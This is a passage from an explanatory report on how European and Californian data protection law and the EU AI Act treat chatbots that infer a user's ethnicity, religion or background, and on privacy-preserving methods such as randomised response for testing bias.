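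Article 9 also generally prohibits processing "special categories" of data. These include data about a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. The law firm Matheson explains in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* that a company needs both an Article 9 exception and an ordinary legal basis. The company's legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. For a chatbot, the most relevant exception is the user's explicit consent to a specified purpose.

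Culture is not on the list of special categories, but a guess about a user's culture can easily reveal something that is. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this kind of indirect disclosure in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022, case C-184/20). A Lithuanian law required officials to declare their private interests, and the country's ethics commission published the declarations online. Each declaration included the name of the official's spouse or partner, from which a reader could work out the official's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing such data counts as processing a special category, because the name could reveal sexual orientation through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction" (quoted by Mason Hayes & Curran).

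In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. So if a chatbot records that Ana is probably Catholic because she asked about Easter, the entry falls under Article 9 even if she is Buddhist.

Lawyers still disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Almost every surname carries some information about ethnic origin. If that were enough, every customer list would be special-category data, and a shop would need explicit consent to address a parcel. On a narrower reading, whether a name is special-category data depends on what the company does with it. Article 9 would then cover a chatbot that runs "Tanaka" through a culture detector, but not one that only displays the name.

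Country of birth is a harder case. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), which concerned discrimination law, the Court held that country of birth alone can't establish a person's ethnic origin. But it also described ethnic groups as sharing such things as nationality, religion, language and cultural background. A detector that combines Ana's birthplace with her surname and languages is collecting that kind of evidence. The table applies these rulings to some possible entries in her profile.

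| Entry | Does Article 9 apply? |
|---|---|
| "Keep e-mails to my manager formal" | No, though the entry is personal data |
| "Probably of Japanese descent" | Yes |
| "Probably Catholic" | Yes, even if the guess is wrong |
| "Grew up in São Paulo" | Arguable, and more likely if other data in the profile point to her ethnic origin |
| "Prefers indirect criticism", inferred from her surname | Arguable, since the entry names no group but the system went through one to reach it |

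It is also unclear how Article 9 applies to a guess that the system never writes down. Probes can sometimes read a user's apparent gender or status from a model's internal state while it answers. A regulator could regard that state as processing or as a by-product of reading the message.

Explicit consent would resolve many of these doubts, but it is difficult to obtain properly. The company would have to tell Ana beforehand what it intends to infer and why. "To improve your experience" is too vague. A precise request might read, "May we estimate your ethnic background from your name to adjust our tone?" Many people would probably refuse, and it would be easier for the company to ask them directly what tone they want.

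The GDPR may soon change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their position on a package of amendments. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Commission had proposed exempting pseudonymised data (stored under a code instead of a name) from the regulation. The Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data, as White also reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but would let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of their legitimate interests, subject to a right to object. The amendments are not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

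### Seeing, correcting and moving an inference

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, Ana can demand a copy of all the personal data a company holds about her, including its guesses. Participants in the ChatGPT audit used this right to get their records.

The right to data portability, in Article 20, is narrower. It lets Ana receive her data in a structured, machine-readable format and, where technically feasible, have one company send it directly to another. But it covers only data that she "provided", and only if the company processes it automatically on the basis of her consent or a contract. Guidance from European regulators counts records of what a person did, such as a search history, as "provided", but not the company's conclusions about that person. Ana could therefore take her instruction about formal e-mails to a new assistant, but the old assistant's company would not have to transfer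 its guess that she prefers indirectness. She might be glad to leave that guess behind, but she would lose more if the assistant had correctly learned over three years how she likes to plan a project.

Ana can also have inaccurate data corrected, but it isn't obvious how that right applies to probabilities. If an entry gives her a 50 per cent chance of having grown up in Brazil, the company could reply that the entry accurately records its estimate. She would do better to object to the company making the estimate at all.

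### California

California generally allows businesses to process sensitive information and gives people a right to limit it, whereas the GDPR forbids such processing unless an exception applies. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, sensitive information includes racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, and citizenship or immigration status. The Act also counts as personal information any inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or attitudes. If Ana lived in San Francisco, a business that had given her notice could use her ethnic origin until she told it to stop.

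The Californian statute also expressly makes purpose matter, a point that is still open in Europe. The right to limit covers sensitive information only when a business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about a person. A business that uses Ana's surname only to address her is therefore treated differently from one that uses it to guess her background. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see the inferences it generated internally.

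Fenwick and colleagues think neither law goes far enough on data portability. They argue that people have only partial and often illusory control over their data as long as they must request copies from the companies that hold it. They want people to be free to gather their data in a secure personal space.

### Voices and accents

People increasingly speak to chatbots aloud, and a voice carries cues that typed text does not. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals in order to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists two bans that a July 2026 amendment added to the same article, but they concern sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

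The Act defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A voice recording that software has analysed for accent seems to fit this definition. If so, an assistant that inferred Ana's race from her voice would be illegal in Lisbon, whatever it did with the result.

It is less clear whether an assistant may infer that Ana is Brazilian. Article 5 mentions race but not nationality, language or ethnic origin, whereas the GDPR lists both racial and ethnic origin. A developer could argue that a Brazilian accent shows where somebody learned Portuguese but not their race, since Brazilians can be of any race. A regulator could answer that, for many accents, origin and race are so closely correlated that inferring one amounts to inferring the other. The Act also excludes categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial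 service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. Choosing a speech recogniser for Brazilian pronunciation might qualify, but softening the advice about Ana's manager because of Ana's accent probably would not.

Accent detection that is not covered by the ban can still count as high-risk if it sorts people by sensitive or protected characteristics. Duties for such systems, such as testing and documentation, were due to apply in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

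The ban does not cover guesses based on Ana's name or typed words, because these are not normally biometric data. A conclusion that would be lawful, with explicit consent, when drawn from her surname could be illegal when drawn from her voice. The GDPR applies in both cases. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the amendments marked, shows that the Act leaves data protection law in force, apart from two articles.

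### Testing for fairness without group data

One of those two exceptions exists because privacy and fairness can conflict. Suppose a culture detector is right for 94 per cent of non-migrants but only 20 per cent of migrants, who make up 5 per cent of users. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent, which looks fine. To discover the problem, the developer has to know which users are migrants, the kind of information the law discourages companies from collecting. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) analyses this conflict between non-discrimination and data protection law.

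The AI Act originally made an exception only for the providers of high-risk systems, which would have left out most chatbots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened it in July, on the ground that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest. Under the new *Article 4a*, the companies that build or use any AI system or model may process special-category data to look for bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. Several conditions apply:

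- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data, protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls and documents access to it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

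The article doesn't require a company to test its detector. It also doesn't permit personalisation, so a company that collects Ana's ethnic origin to check its detector can't use that information to choose the tone of its replies to her.

The Commission had proposed allowing companies to process sensitive data where "necessary", but the Council and Parliament raised the standard to "strictly necessary". Two European data protection bodies had recommended the stricter standard in January, according to the National Law Review. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected to the approach itself, arguing that the proposal made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on companies. It said this was especially dangerous for groups who already face discrimination.

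Under the first condition, developers have to start with synthetic data. They can invent users, give them names or dialects associated with a group, and compare the answers. This requires no information about real people. However, Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group often lead to opposite conclusions. A developer could cite that result as evidence that synthetic tests are not enough, though a regulator might reply that it is a reason to run better ones.

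Volunteers are another source. PRISM participants reported their own ethnicity and religion, so researchers can test models on their conversations without guessing. A company could also ask some users for explicit consent. But the people with the most to fear from disclosure are the least likely to agree, so the test may miss those it is meant to protect. Estimating ethnicity from surnames avoids asking, but it is itself a sensitive inference, and its errors can hide the disparity the auditor is looking for.

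An independent body could also hold the group labels and report only totals to the company. The company would then not have the labels itself, but if it relied on Article 4a, the condition about other parties might prevent it from passing special-category data to that body.

Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, avoids keeping a reliable label for anyone. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot is more likely to advise users to keep quiet about mistakes if they were raised in Brazil. The company asks a user, Ana, whether she grew up in Brazil and tells her to toss a coin in private. On heads, she answers truthfully. On tails, she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. People raised in Brazil will say yes 75 per cent of the time, and everyone else 25 per cent.

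If 10 per cent of users grew up in Brazil, a quarter of those who say yes really did, compared with 3.6 per cent of those who say no. Now suppose the chatbot gives the advice to 40 per cent of users raised in Brazil and 30 per cent of the rest. The company will see rates of 32.5 per cent among people who said yes and 30.4 per cent among those who said no. It can recover the true gap by dividing the observed one by the difference in how many of each group grew up in Brazil:

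true gap = (32.5 − 30.4) / (0.25 − 0.036) ≈ 10 percentage points

Each answer is still personal data, because a yes raises the probability that Ana grew up in Brazil from 10 to 25 per cent. The noise also means that the company needs about nine times as many people to get the same precision as it would with truthful answers. If only 1 per cent of users grew up in Brazil, as in the invented Toronto service, it needs about 77 times as many.
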